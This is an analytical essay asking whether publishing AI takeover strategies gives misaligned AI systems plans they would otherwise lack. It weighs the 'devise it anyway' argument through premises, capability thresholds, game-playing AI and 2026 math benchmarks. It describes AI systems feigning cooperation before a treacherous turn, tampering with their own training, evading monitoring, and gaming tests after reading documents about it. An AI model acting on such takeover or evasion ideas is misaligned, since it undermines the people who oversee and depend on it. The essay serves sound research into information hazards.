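# Would a Capable Misaligned AI Devise Any Published Takeover Strategy Anyway?

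## What is the argument, and who makes it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain irreversible power over human affairs. Researchers and storytellers have described how one might happen, some of them in detail. Critics object that these descriptions may do harm, because AI systems learn from what people write. A common reply, the "devise it anyway" argument, is that any AI able to carry out such a plan could also think of it, so withholding the plan protects nobody. People rely on this argument when deciding what to publish.

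### Takeover stories and how they reach an AI

The AI in these descriptions is nearly always misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such aims can arise without anyone planting them. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, and a system can score well for reasons other than the ones its developers hoped for. In the typical story, the system behaves well while people can still switch it off and acts against them once they no longer can. Writers on AI risk call that moment the treacherous turn.

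*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) follows the pattern closely. A company trains a system named U3 through loops of self-improvement, and U3 comes to automate the company's research. Its reasoning is opaque and some people worry about its aims, but the work continues because commercial and geopolitical competition is intense. U3 develops its own aims while appearing cooperative, becomes superintelligent (far more able than humans at nearly everything) and secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast told as a narrative, from near-future AI agents to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the disaster begins when a researcher starts a training run and goes out to the bars. The system being trained comes to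 suspect that it is like the AI in a takeover scenario because the scenario matches its circumstances.

Why a takeover strategy was written affects how dangerous it could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a takeover story in the middle of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with caveats, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, that it is only an example. In the book's online FAQ, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say it was plausible and easy to write. They wanted to tie their abstract arguments together, and they have found that some people feel the danger more when they picture one particular path to disaster. Their fictional AI, Sable, has many options, and the plot follows one chosen arbitrarily. A story written for that purpose need not contain a good plan. Analysts also write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm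 could come about and are meant to be accurate. The term "published strategy" covers both, meaning any publicly available description of how an AI, or people using one, could gain power that others could not take back.

Most published text reaches an AI through pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the public internet. Pretraining adjusts the model's numerical settings rather than storing the text itself. Afterward, the model can restate some passages almost word for word and give the gist of many more, but it shows no trace of others. A story that appears after developers have collected their data can affect only later models.

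A system can also read a text while it works. Many current systems search the web and open documents during a task, and any page they open, even one published that morning, becomes part of the material they reason over. This is true however much text the model saw in pretraining.

Critics of writing about AI takeover worry that a text might give an AI a plan it lacked, or make the AI more likely to act like the villain. *Jacob Watts shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, raises the second worry. It argues that contests for stories of AI going wrong are probably net negative, because developers train their models on internet text and the stories show a good agent starting to behave badly. The essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* raises both worries, warning that training data might make an AI more "evil" and also better at getting around security and monitoring.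 It proposes remedies for AI companies rather than writers. Researchers would build a dataset to measure the effect in existing models and compare countermeasures at small scale, and a company would then run those countermeasures at large scale.

The "devise it anyway" argument addresses only the concern that a published strategy could give an AI a plan it would otherwise lack. An AI that could work out the strategy alone could still be more disposed to try it because of what it had read.

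### The argument in its own words

By 2022 the reply was circulating among people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, as they discussed which of their own results to keep private. Obscurity provides most of the protection against human rivals, because hardly anyone reads a theoretical post closely enough to use it. An AI in training, however, has time to read everything. One participant still thought that controlling which alignment writing went into training data would have very little effect. The participant reasoned that a system capable of taking over the world could generate the ideas unaided, and that a few texts would not change the motives of a system that strongly wanted to take over. The first claim is about ability and the second about motive, and either could be true without the other.

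Another participant agreed that the concern was minor but thought published text could matter more to an AI partway through its training. Such an AI might be clever enough to consider tampering with that training but not clever enough to see how the tampering could go wrong. It might misjudge its own values and lock the mistake in, or design a successor with the wrong ones.

Readers of takeover fiction were having much the same argument. One of them argued that most of the stories include a step requiring enormous ability, such as building nanobots that seize the world, and that a system able to do that could presumably also think of a treacherous turn. The same reader thought the opposite was not completely implausible and had some worry about public discussion, though far less than about whether people reach correct agreement on how risky AI is. This early version of the argument included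 reservations that people tend to leave out when they repeat it.

It is missing from the book FAQ's answer to *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, probably the most prominent statement since. An AI "smart enough to be dangerous", Yudkowsky and Soares write there, is smart enough to see for itself that "resources are useful" and that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The coffee line is about a machine on an errand: whatever the errand, a machine that someone has switched off will fail at it, so almost any goal gives a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that worldwide silence, even if anyone could arrange it, would have effectively no impact on the dangers from superintelligence while crippling humanity's ability to respond. (They add that an AI which turns unsafe because people criticise it is a bad design in any case.)

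*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to s-risks, possible futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Some people avoid publicly discussing the possibility that a future AI will extort people by threatening to create such suffering, in case the discussion gives an AI the idea. The writer thinks this caution is commendable but mistaken, because an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will not need anyone's help to think of threats, and a small closed circle is unlikely to solve a hard problem. The writer also argues that the threat would be useless, since a president told that vast numbers of simulated beings will suffer would ignore it, and conventional threats take less effort.

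A commenter replied that the arguments had merit but were not new, and objected mainly to posting them. The subject was a potential information hazard, meaning true information that someone could use to cause harm once it spreads. When several people can each release such information alone, the least worried person decides for everyone, a problem known in this field as the unilateralist's curse. The commenter recommended thorough private discussion with people who worry more before posting anything publicly. The writer answered that this had already happened with "a bunch of people" and had changed nothing. The exchange ended without either of them showing much evidence about what an AI would or would not think of.

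### Four claims that get run together

That post gives three reasons why a superintelligence will already know about threats: it is vastly more intelligent than the people writing, it will have read the whole internet, and threats are "super obvious". People who write takeover scenarios also argue that one more text hardly matters. All four are offered as reasons that publishing does no harm, but they are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

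On intelligence, the post compares the worry about publishing takeover strategies to a snail worrying that it might tip humans off about slime. The comparison assumes a large gap in ability between writer and reader. That gap exists by definition for a superintelligence, but the comparison gives no information about a near-human-level AI, a system roughly as able as skilled people at planning and research, better at some tasks and worse at others. A decent chess player can spring an opening trap from a book that they would never have found at the board. If AI systems can likewise execute some strategies before they can invent them, there is a period in which reading a published strategy could let a system use one it would not have devised. Researchers could test for this by giving a system the goal without the text, seeing what it comes up with, and checking separately whether it could carry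 out the published version.

Scott Alexander, one of the writers behind *AI 2027*, makes a similar point about far more innocent material in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He thinks AIs currently benefit when he reviews the evidence on a question and writes a good summary, but that in a few years they will do this equally well themselves. This version of the "devise it anyway" argument implies that human writing is useful to AIs until then.

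The claim that an idea is too simple to need teaching can hold even if the AI isn't brilliant, and the evidence for it is historical. If people in unconnected times and places kept finding an idea, it is easy to find, and a modest system will probably find it too. Threats pass this test easily. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* cites ancestors who promised eternal torment to the disobedient, as well as drug cartels and authoritarian regimes. The idea that resources are useful also passes.

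But the FAQ's examples are motives and very general tactics. An AI that understands why resources are useful still has to decide which ones to pursue, in what order, and how to avoid being noticed, and a detailed strategy consists mostly of those decisions. The examples therefore don't fully support the FAQ's conclusion, which covers all talk of AI dangers. This may not matter for a superintelligence, but for a weaker AI the details may be the hard part, and we can't infer that it would work them out just because it would arrive at the motive.

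In principle, a search can show whether someone has already published a strategy, and quite often someone has. A reader's comment on Transformer, a newsletter about AI, argues that censoring alignment discussions out of training data would help but not suffice, because the idea that it is good to be powerful is scattered all over the internet. Prior publication can excuse publishing a strategy again, but not publishing it for the first time.

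Sources also disagree about how much is already public. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* finds it implausible that all the key threat models are. It argues that threat models improve as AI advances, because analysts can make more realistic assumptions about what systems can do and what safeguards they will face. The writer would worry much more about an AI drawing on today's biological threat models than on those of the early 2000s, since many of the riskiest biotechnologies were not under discussion then. The post also says that people who study s-risks have successfully kept many of their most worrying threat models private. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, by contrast, claims that the information is already out. The two can both be right, because the general idea of a threat is public while the particular scenarios, by the first post's account,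 are not. Someone deciding whether to publish a particular scenario needs to know whether that scenario is already public.

The last claim is that any new scenario adds little to what has already been written. The AI Futures Project, a group of scenario writers led by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes this claim most clearly in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. After the project published *AI 2027*, some readers told its writers that they might cause the misalignment they hoped to prevent. The writers reply that anything they write is "a drop in the ocean", because thousands of stories about good and bad AIs already exist, along with millions about good and bad people. They also expect later training, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, to outweigh what a model picked up from pretraining. (OpenAI researchers found something similar in *How far does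 alignment midtraining generalize?*, where further training swamped the effect of documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AIs in cases unlike those the model had trained on.) If experiments ever show a serious problem, the project wants AI companies to clean their data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop writing about the subject. Its writers still use scenarios. Kokotajlo has discussed with Lawfare a newer document, "AI 2040", in which he and his co-authors test a plan for delaying superintelligence by writing out in detail how it might unfold.

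The AI Futures Project, though, is answering the worry about villains, and its reply depends on how much text it takes to shift a model's behaviour, not on the AI's ingenuity. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often games its tests, and the models then gamed tests more. *Consider keeping your threat models private* notes that the larger dataset ran to 150 million tokens, about 112 million words, and that most of the change had appeared by 59 million tokens. No small group of authors writes that much on one threat. Kokotajlo and his co-writers allow an exception in a footnote. If their scenario proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the AI in their story in particular, and the thousands of other stories would then dilute its influence less.

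The small share of pretraining text that describes takeover plans is less reassuring when the worry is that a model will learn a plan, not a tendency. A model may need many examples to pick up a tendency, but a method can be useful after one clear statement, and language models do learn some facts from very few repetitions. The small share is even less reassuring when an AI agent can search for text while it works. An agent looking for a way past an obstacle gets the most relevant page, regardless of the trillions of other words in its pretraining data.

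*Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes that most threat modelling can probably stay public, but recommends holding back risks that nobody has discussed publicly, risks that are highly non-obvious (because, say, only a specialist would recognise them), and risks that would be especially horrific. The claim that a strategy is already out fails for undiscussed risks, and the claim that it needs no teaching fails for non-obvious ones. The quantity of published material also offers little protection if the reader is an agent with a search engine. That leaves the claim that the AI would have thought of such a strategy unaided, and the people who make that claim most confidently have a superintelligence in mind.

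## What has to be true for the argument to work?

People usually state the "devise it anyway" argument in one sentence, which may be enough if the AI is a superintelligence. To see whether it also covers weaker systems, we need the steps in between. The argument applies to one published strategy at a time and has four premises:

1. An AI is dangerous, as far as this strategy goes, only if it is able to carry the strategy out.
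2. Any AI able to carry out the strategy would have come up with it without reading it.
3. Coming up with the strategy would cost that AI very little.
4. Reading about the strategy changes nothing else about the AI, such as its aims or its willingness to act on them.

If all four premises are true, publishing the strategy adds practically no risk from misaligned AI. A misaligned AI that can't carry out the strategy has no use for the text. An AI that can carry it out would have had the strategy anyway, at about the same time and for about the same effort, and reading the text makes it no more likely to act. So anyone who thinks publishing makes an AI takeover more likely has to reject at least one premise.

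People who doubt that a near-human-level AI could invent every strategy it could carry out reject premise 2. People who think that reading saves the work of searching reject premise 3, because reading a strategy could spare an AI months of search or a string of failed attempts that its developers might notice. The worry that writing about an idea makes an AI more likely to adopt it conflicts with premise 4.

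The philosopher Jakob Stenseke makes a different case against premise 4 in *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (2025). He argues that open discussion of how to control a superintelligent AI may make humanity look threatening to it. He also argues that a misaligned AI could use published work on control to defeat the methods described there, which is a problem for premise 2 if the AI could not have guessed its controllers' plans. He is undecided about whether people should stop discussing the subject.

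Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give an example that is awkward for premise 4, which concerns whether text changes how a model behaves. In a footnote to the FAQ of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recount that version 3 of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, declared itself "MechaHitler", and that version 4 then read the posts about this and took on the same identity. They blame xAI's engineering, not the people who posted, which seems fair, but by their account the posts still changed how the model behaved.

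Premise 1 is nearly self-evident when the AI acts alone. It becomes doubtful once people are involved, because a person may have the money, laboratory or official position that the AI lacks, and together they may carry out a strategy that neither could alone. If the adversary is a person with no AI, premise 2 clearly fails, since people routinely do things they have read about but would never have invented.

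### Two thresholds and the window between them

Premise 2 compares two levels of capability. The *execution threshold* is the level at which a system could carry out a given strategy if it knew of it. The *devising threshold* is the level at which a system would come up with the strategy without having read it. If the devising threshold is lower, any system able to carry out the strategy would already have devised it, and premise 2 is true. If the execution threshold is lower, systems between the two thresholds could carry out the strategy but would not have devised it. Only systems in this range, the *window*, gain a usable plan by reading the strategy.

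Suppose a strategy has an execution threshold of 60 and a devising threshold of 75, both invented numbers. A system at 50 couldn't carry out the strategy even after reading it, a system at 90 could devise it unaided, and a system at 65 could carry it out but would need to read it first. AI improves in steps as developers finish new models, and a large enough step can skip the window between the two thresholds. If each model is 30 points better than the last, the first to reach 60 lands somewhere between 60 and 90, and about half of that range is inside the window. If each model is 5 points better, the first to reach 60 is certain to land inside. Someone who accepts that the window exists can therefore still doubt that any system will ever be in it if they expect AI to jump from harmless to superintelligent, but not if they expect gradual progress.

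A single scale of capability is a simplification, because a system can be ahead of people in some ways and behind them in others. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches possibilities that humans find hard to handle. Such a system could devise strategies that no person has thought of, yet fall short of the threshold for devising published ones that look no harder to us.

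Planning could be one of the argument's weak spots. In a forum discussion of how a takeover might unfold, one participant relayed the suggestion that the first AI agents able to threaten humanity may be unusually bad at making plans, or may need unusually large resources to find good ones. This could widen the window in which an AI can carry out a takeover strategy but not devise it. The suggestion was also that these agents cope badly when a plan goes wrong, which would hold back execution too, so it is hard to know whether the threshold for devising a strategy or the threshold for executing one would move more.

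The execution threshold also depends on what people allow a system to do. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, money, rights and people who listen to them, and that an AI's power may likewise depend on what society grants it. If so, a company could push a system over the execution threshold by giving it bank accounts and administrator passwords. The system could then carry out more strategies without being any better at devising them.

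### Why being able to do something is not being able to invent it

Playing a chess trap from a book is much easier than inventing it. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each, and the number multiplies with every further move. Inventing an opening requires searching these possibilities and judging which distant positions are good, while playing one from a book only requires remembering one sequence and how to answer the likely departures from it. Even the best players do some of this borrowing today. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, chess programs are now indispensable for study, especially for preparing openings.

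Grace thinks human power in general works this way. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average ability in twenty-first-century America, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is no more intelligent than Alice, but he can use what other people discovered and passed on, and his society coordinates far better than hers. If this is right, nearly everyone can carry out far more than they could invent, and we should expect the same of an AI about as able as a person. Grace thinks AI systems plausibly share in the common stock of knowledge, if most of what matters is on the internet. Published strategies are part of that stock.

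Her argument also gives some reassurance to people who publish takeover strategies. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, she writes, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not expect to outdo whole societies. That puts the execution threshold for many takeover strategies well above human level, and a system that capable is more likely to have passed the devising threshold as well.

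The chess comparison also has a limit. A memorized opening runs out, often because the opponent plays a move that isn't in the book, and then the player has to think for herself. A takeover strategy would run out sooner because people notice things and react. The AI would have to repair the plan repeatedly, and an AI that can repair a complicated plan may not be far from being able to make one. This is probably the best reason to think the window is narrow for long, involved strategies.

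Much therefore depends on whether a strategy is hard to devise or hard to carry out. Emptying a bank vault is easy to think of but very hard to do, so the devising threshold is far below the execution threshold, and premise 2 holds for plans like that. Premise 2 may fail for strategies that depend on an unobvious idea but take only fairly ordinary steps once someone has had it. How many takeover strategies are of that kind, and how well current systems invent them, are empirical questions.

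### Why the gap should close for a much smarter system

The case for premise 2 is much stronger when the AI is far more capable than the people whose strategies it might read. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if the strategy it chooses always does at least as well by the agent's own preferences as the best one you can think of for the same purpose. It adds that such an agent must be able to think of any useful strategy that you could.

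The "devise it anyway" argument follows easily if an AI is efficient relative to all of humanity. Any published strategy is one that a human thought of, so the AI's own choice is by definition at least as good, and it gains nothing by reading the published one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* reaches much the same conclusion, listing the ability to "deploy at least any tactic a human can think of" among the things that this kind of efficiency is sufficient for.

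This reasoning supports a slightly weaker claim than premise 2, namely that the AI would come up with the published strategy or another at least as good. Defenders of the argument should prefer this version because it is easier to satisfy and still yields the conclusion. If an AI already has a better plan, it doesn't matter whether it also thought of the published one.

Efficiency is a demanding standard, though. By Arbital's account, nobody knows of an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. The entry, which predates today's systems, judged that even the chess programs of its time were not good enough for every apparent mistake to turn out to be a good move. It also discusses corporations, whose share prices often rise as soon as they correct something many investors already knew was a mistake, such as keeping the wrong chief executive. The analogy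 is loose, since a company may have heard the advice and ignored it, but large companies can do things that no individual can, and outsiders can still see better strategies than the ones those companies follow.

Whether an AI is efficient also depends on whom it is compared with. An ordinary person should treat a chess program as efficient relative to them, while a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move. Similarly, an AI could be far better at strategy than nearly everyone who writes about takeover and still not be efficient relative to the whole published record, which contains the best ideas of many specialists. Reading that record is pointless for the AI only if it can match all of them at their best, in subjects as different as biology and computer security.

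Commenters on the encyclopedia raised a version of this problem. One wrote that the safety problem doesn't seem to change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way, and that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost nothing. Someone defending the concept granted that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". A commenter on the other entry complained that discussions of AI safety slide between extremely powerful agents and intermediate systems, which are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, and where most of the key difficulties may lie.

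The same complaint applies to the "devise it anyway" argument, since the first AI able to carry out a takeover strategy may be far from efficient. Grace distinguishes two ways superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly. It could become exceptionally intelligent, or highly destructive ideas could be available to "minds only mildly beyond our own". The argument is strongest in the first case. In the second, it matters a great deal whether the AI finds the destructive idea by itself or reads it in a document.

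### Why a much smarter AI would probably use something else

Yudkowsky also argues that we can't predict exactly what much smarter agents will do. People often call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

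*Vingean uncertainty*, a wiki page on LessWrong, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it did. Its programmers were much weaker players than it was, so they can't have known its moves in advance, but they did know that it would steer toward positions where it won. As an agent gets smarter than us, we become less sure of its next action but more sure of the result.

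The page reconciles those two things with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. At every turn, you have the same expectations about where Deep Blue and RandomBlue will move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has blundered, whereas if Deep Blue does, you conclude that it has seen something you missed.

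According to a Future of Life Institute page, professional Go players thought DeepMind's program AlphaGo was making mistakes because they expected a strong opponent to build up visible territory early. AlphaGo's objective was to win the game, and it did so without a large early lead in territory. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer in their book's FAQ, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they could easily predict that the chess program Stockfish 17 would win, even though they could not guess its moves.

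An AI far smarter than us would probably use a takeover strategy that nobody has published. Humans thought of every published strategy, but a much smarter AI would choose from a larger set. It would use a published strategy only if the best option happened to be one that people had already found. Defenders may also have prepared for the published strategies. We might not understand some of the AI's options even if we saw them. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house because they would lack the facts that explain why it works.

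In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls his own takeover scenario a "lower-bound model". He means that a powerful AI could do at least that well, and he isn't forecasting what it would choose. An AI's approach might not resemble the strategies people write. One forum writer notes that humans need a simple grand plan that many people can coordinate around, whereas chess programs constantly change plans. The writer guesses that an AI could pursue a thousand plans at once.

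The expectation that a capable AI would devise something new fails in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as tic-tac-toe, but taking over the world is not one of them. Chess is a more troubling case. The Effective Altruism Forum post on forecasting argues that chess programs rediscovered many of the openings humans already played, and did not crush humans by finding counterintuitive secrets in the opening. It suggests that perhaps the biggest lessons for human players were to push one particular pawn a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns to restrict an opponent. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a reason to expect some overlap, because very different goals can lead to very similar strategies, and two very powerful chess programs are more likely than weaker ones to solve a given problem in the same way.

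A superintelligence might therefore share its broad approach with published scenarios, such as staying hidden until it is strong, but differ in the details. The argument still holds in that case, since such an AI would have found the broad approach itself. Vingean uncertainty, the difficulty of predicting exactly what a smarter agent will do, is much less reassuring for an AI only slightly more capable than people, because the best plan available to it may well be one it has read.

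### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented figures makes it easier to see where people disagree. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the first dangerous system lies in the window for some published strategy, a 10% chance that a system in the window tries the strategy, and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds. Publishing then adds 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.003 to the probability of a takeover, or 0.3 percentage points. If the first chance is 1% instead of 15%, publishing adds 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

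| Chance the first dangerous system is in the window | Chance it then tries the strategy | Chance it succeeds | Risk added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 20% | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02 points |
| 0% | 10% | 20% | none |

The higher figure is a 0.3% chance, which is a lot for an outcome nobody could reverse. The lower one is 0.02%.

The three inputs are multiplied together, so dividing the chance of an attempt by fifteen would shrink the result just as much. But the "devise it anyway" argument bears only on the window, not on whether an AI would attempt a takeover or succeed at one. Two people could agree about both of those and still disagree about publishing, because one expects the first dangerous system to be barely capable enough and the other expects it to be far beyond us. If premise 2 is true, the chance of falling in the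 window is zero, and the other numbers don't matter. Someone who accepted the 1% figure for the window would need the chances of attempt and success to multiply to 30% instead of 2% to get back to 0.3 points, for example a 60% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance that it works.

The calculation probably overstates the effect of the window, because it assumes that a system without the text has no plan. Suppose the system would have been just as likely to try its own plan, with a 5% chance of success. Publishing then raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%, and the estimate of added risk falls from 0.3 points to about 0.23. Any benefit to defenders from reading the same text would also have to be subtracted.

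It also leaves out premise 4, which can matter more than the window when the window is small. Take the case with a 1% chance of lying in the window, so that there is a 99% chance that the system could have devised the strategy itself. Suppose that reading about the strategy makes such a system more willing to try it, raising the chance of an attempt from 10% to 10.5%, with the same 20% chance of success. That adds 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.20, or about 0.1 percentage points, roughly five times what the window contributes.

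## Can an AI near human level invent what it could carry out?

Premise 2, that any AI able to carry out a strategy would have come up with it unaided, is most doubtful if AI improves gradually. The first dangerous system may then be only about as capable as skilled people, or slightly more so, as in one of the routes to disaster that Grace describes. Whether publishing a strategy adds to the danger from such a system depends on if the system could have found the strategy itself.

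### What a near-human system might miss

In the 2022 discussion about keeping alignment results private, one participant imagined an AI that could tamper with its own training but could not foresee every way this might go wrong. Such an AI might also build other agents to work for it without understanding how groups of agents fail, and lose control to one that pursued a crude proxy for the real goal.

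Such an AI already has a plan but doesn't know the pitfalls. A villain's plot in a story would teach it little, while a careful paper on why such plots fail might help it a good deal. Alignment researchers write many papers of that sort because they want developers to avoid the same mistakes. Another participant asked whether training on related texts, such as descriptions of tricks for evading safety measures and writing that would help a model predict what safety researchers might do, could bring about dangerous language models some months sooner. This worry is more modest than the worry about handing an AI its plan, and harder to dismiss.

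An AI about as able as people could probably devise most published takeover strategies, since people devised them all. But to devise all of them, it would have to match the best contributors to the literature, some of whom were lucky. Similarly, a good physics student can follow nearly every derivation in the textbook but, given time, would rediscover only some of them.

How hard it is to match the published takeover strategies depends on how many people have tried to devise them. Grace allows that a somewhat superhuman mind might get far ahead of humanity in areas where achievement depends on a few very capable people, or where few people are working on the problem. AI takeover may be such an area, since few people have worked on it seriously compared with number theory or military planning, and some of what they published was written to make a point vividly. A near-human-level system that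 spent several working years on the problem might well devise better strategies than those published.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum once tried something similar on a small scale, starting from a human-level AI and writing out a takeover step by step. The writer, who had already thought about AI risk, reported that writing this one story brought up points they hadn't had clearly in mind, including how an AI could exploit rivalry between governments and how important it would be for a human-level model to copy itself into other data centres. The AI in the story needs no takeover literature. It learns that money brings power from biographies of successful people, which nobody would think of withholding, and it knows from old news reports that some hackers made billions. It finds the rest by trial and error, because its training rewards whatever earns the most. However, the story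 is fiction, and the writer decided what the AI would find.

### Go and StarCraft

Several years ago, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced two results in games. A machine did without human ideas in one case and needed them in the other.

The first version of AlphaGo learned from records of strong human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, began with only the rules of Go and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a similar network to imitate human experts. The imitator was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within about a day of training. AlphaGo Zero later won all hundred games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it found many of the standard sequences that human players use in the corners of the board, and later preferred variations that people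 hadn't known.

An idea that is very easy to teach can be hard to find by trial and error. Go beginners learn the ladder, a zigzag capturing sequence, in one of their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero surprised its makers by understanding ladders only much later in its training. So a machine won't necessarily reach a strategy early just because the strategy is simple to explain.

AlphaStar (2019) played StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they mostly can't see. It started by imitating a large collection of human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself until it was better than nearly all ranked human players. A version that DeepMind trained without the human games was much weaker. DeepMind also used human games during self-play, rewarding some agents for putting up buildings in the same order as human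 players. This kept the agents trying strategies that they might otherwise have dropped or never found.

The difference is largely in the feedback. In Go, both players see the whole board, there are at most a few hundred legal moves, and a program can work out exactly what position follows from each. It can play millions of games quickly and get an exact result every time. In StarCraft, a player chooses from an enormous number of possible orders at every moment and gives thousands of them before learning whether they led to a win. Machine-learning researchers call such infrequent feedback a sparse reward. An opening that depends on an expensive building looks wasteful until it wins the game, and an agent making random moves will almost never get that far.

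Real-world strategy is much more like StarCraft, and in some ways harder, because nobody has a complete list of the rules and there is no fast simulator in which to play it a million times. On this evidence, we should expect human examples to matter for a system trying to plan a takeover, which supports the objection.

But the weak version of AlphaStar had seen no human games. A language model that has read most of the internet, apart from one takeover strategy, is more like an AlphaStar trained on all the human games but one. It still knows about coups, sieges, frauds, corporate takeovers and heists. It can also reason in words about whether a plan would work before trying it, which AlphaStar couldn't do. DeepMind's experiment doesn't measure how much removing one game would weaken AlphaStar. The effect would usually be very small, unless that game held the only example of some unusual idea.

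### What AI systems were inventing in 2026

Mathematics offers the best record of what current AI systems can invent, because an unsolved problem has no published answer to copy and software can check a proof. Even so, people have mistaken retrieval for invention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom immediately objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

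Someone who saw only the ten solutions might have concluded that GPT-5 could devise solutions to ten hard problems, when it had shown that it was good at searching the literature. People could easily make the same mistake with takeover strategies. A model that produces an alarming plan may have invented it or may be repeating a forum post, and there may be no expert like Thomas Bloom to recognise the post.

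Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has since built a test that guards against this. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test's 68 problems, which Bloom chose for their significance and difficulty. Nobody had solved any of them as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ended before then can't have learned a solution. Each model works without human help or internet access and gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step.

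Of the five models in the first run, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything, and it solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five. (A graph, in the table, is a set of points with links between some of them.)

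| Problem | What it concerns | Astra's result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the largest number in a set can be if no two selections from the set have the same total | Disproved the conjecture | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Whether a graph that is always nearly two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours | Disproved the conjecture | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers | Proved the conjecture | 4 of 4 |
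| 548 | How many links guarantee that a graph contains every tree of a given size | Proved the conjecture | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Whether a certain family of growth rates all occur among graphs | Proved the conjecture | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. The question dates from 1931, and Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. On problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that such graphs exist however strict the meaning of "nearly", and Astra showed by an elementary argument that they don't. Specialists had missed these ideas for decades, so current systems can do more than repeat what people have told them.

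These results also suggest that the threshold for devising something is gradual. A system at Astra's level seems to solve problem 74 practically every time and problem 548 perhaps one time in three, though the second estimate is very rough because it rests on three attempts. Epoch AI ran two to five full attempts on each of 56 of the other problems, 172 in all, and none succeeded. So whether a system "would have come up with" something depends on its odds per attempt and on how many attempts it gets. A system that finds a strategy one time in three will soon have it if it can keep trying.

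Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also asked whether the repeated solutions used different arguments. After a quick look, they think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. If takeover strategies vary in the same way, withholding one route achieves very little where there are several others, but could achieve more where it is the only one.

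The benchmark probably understates what the models can think of, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

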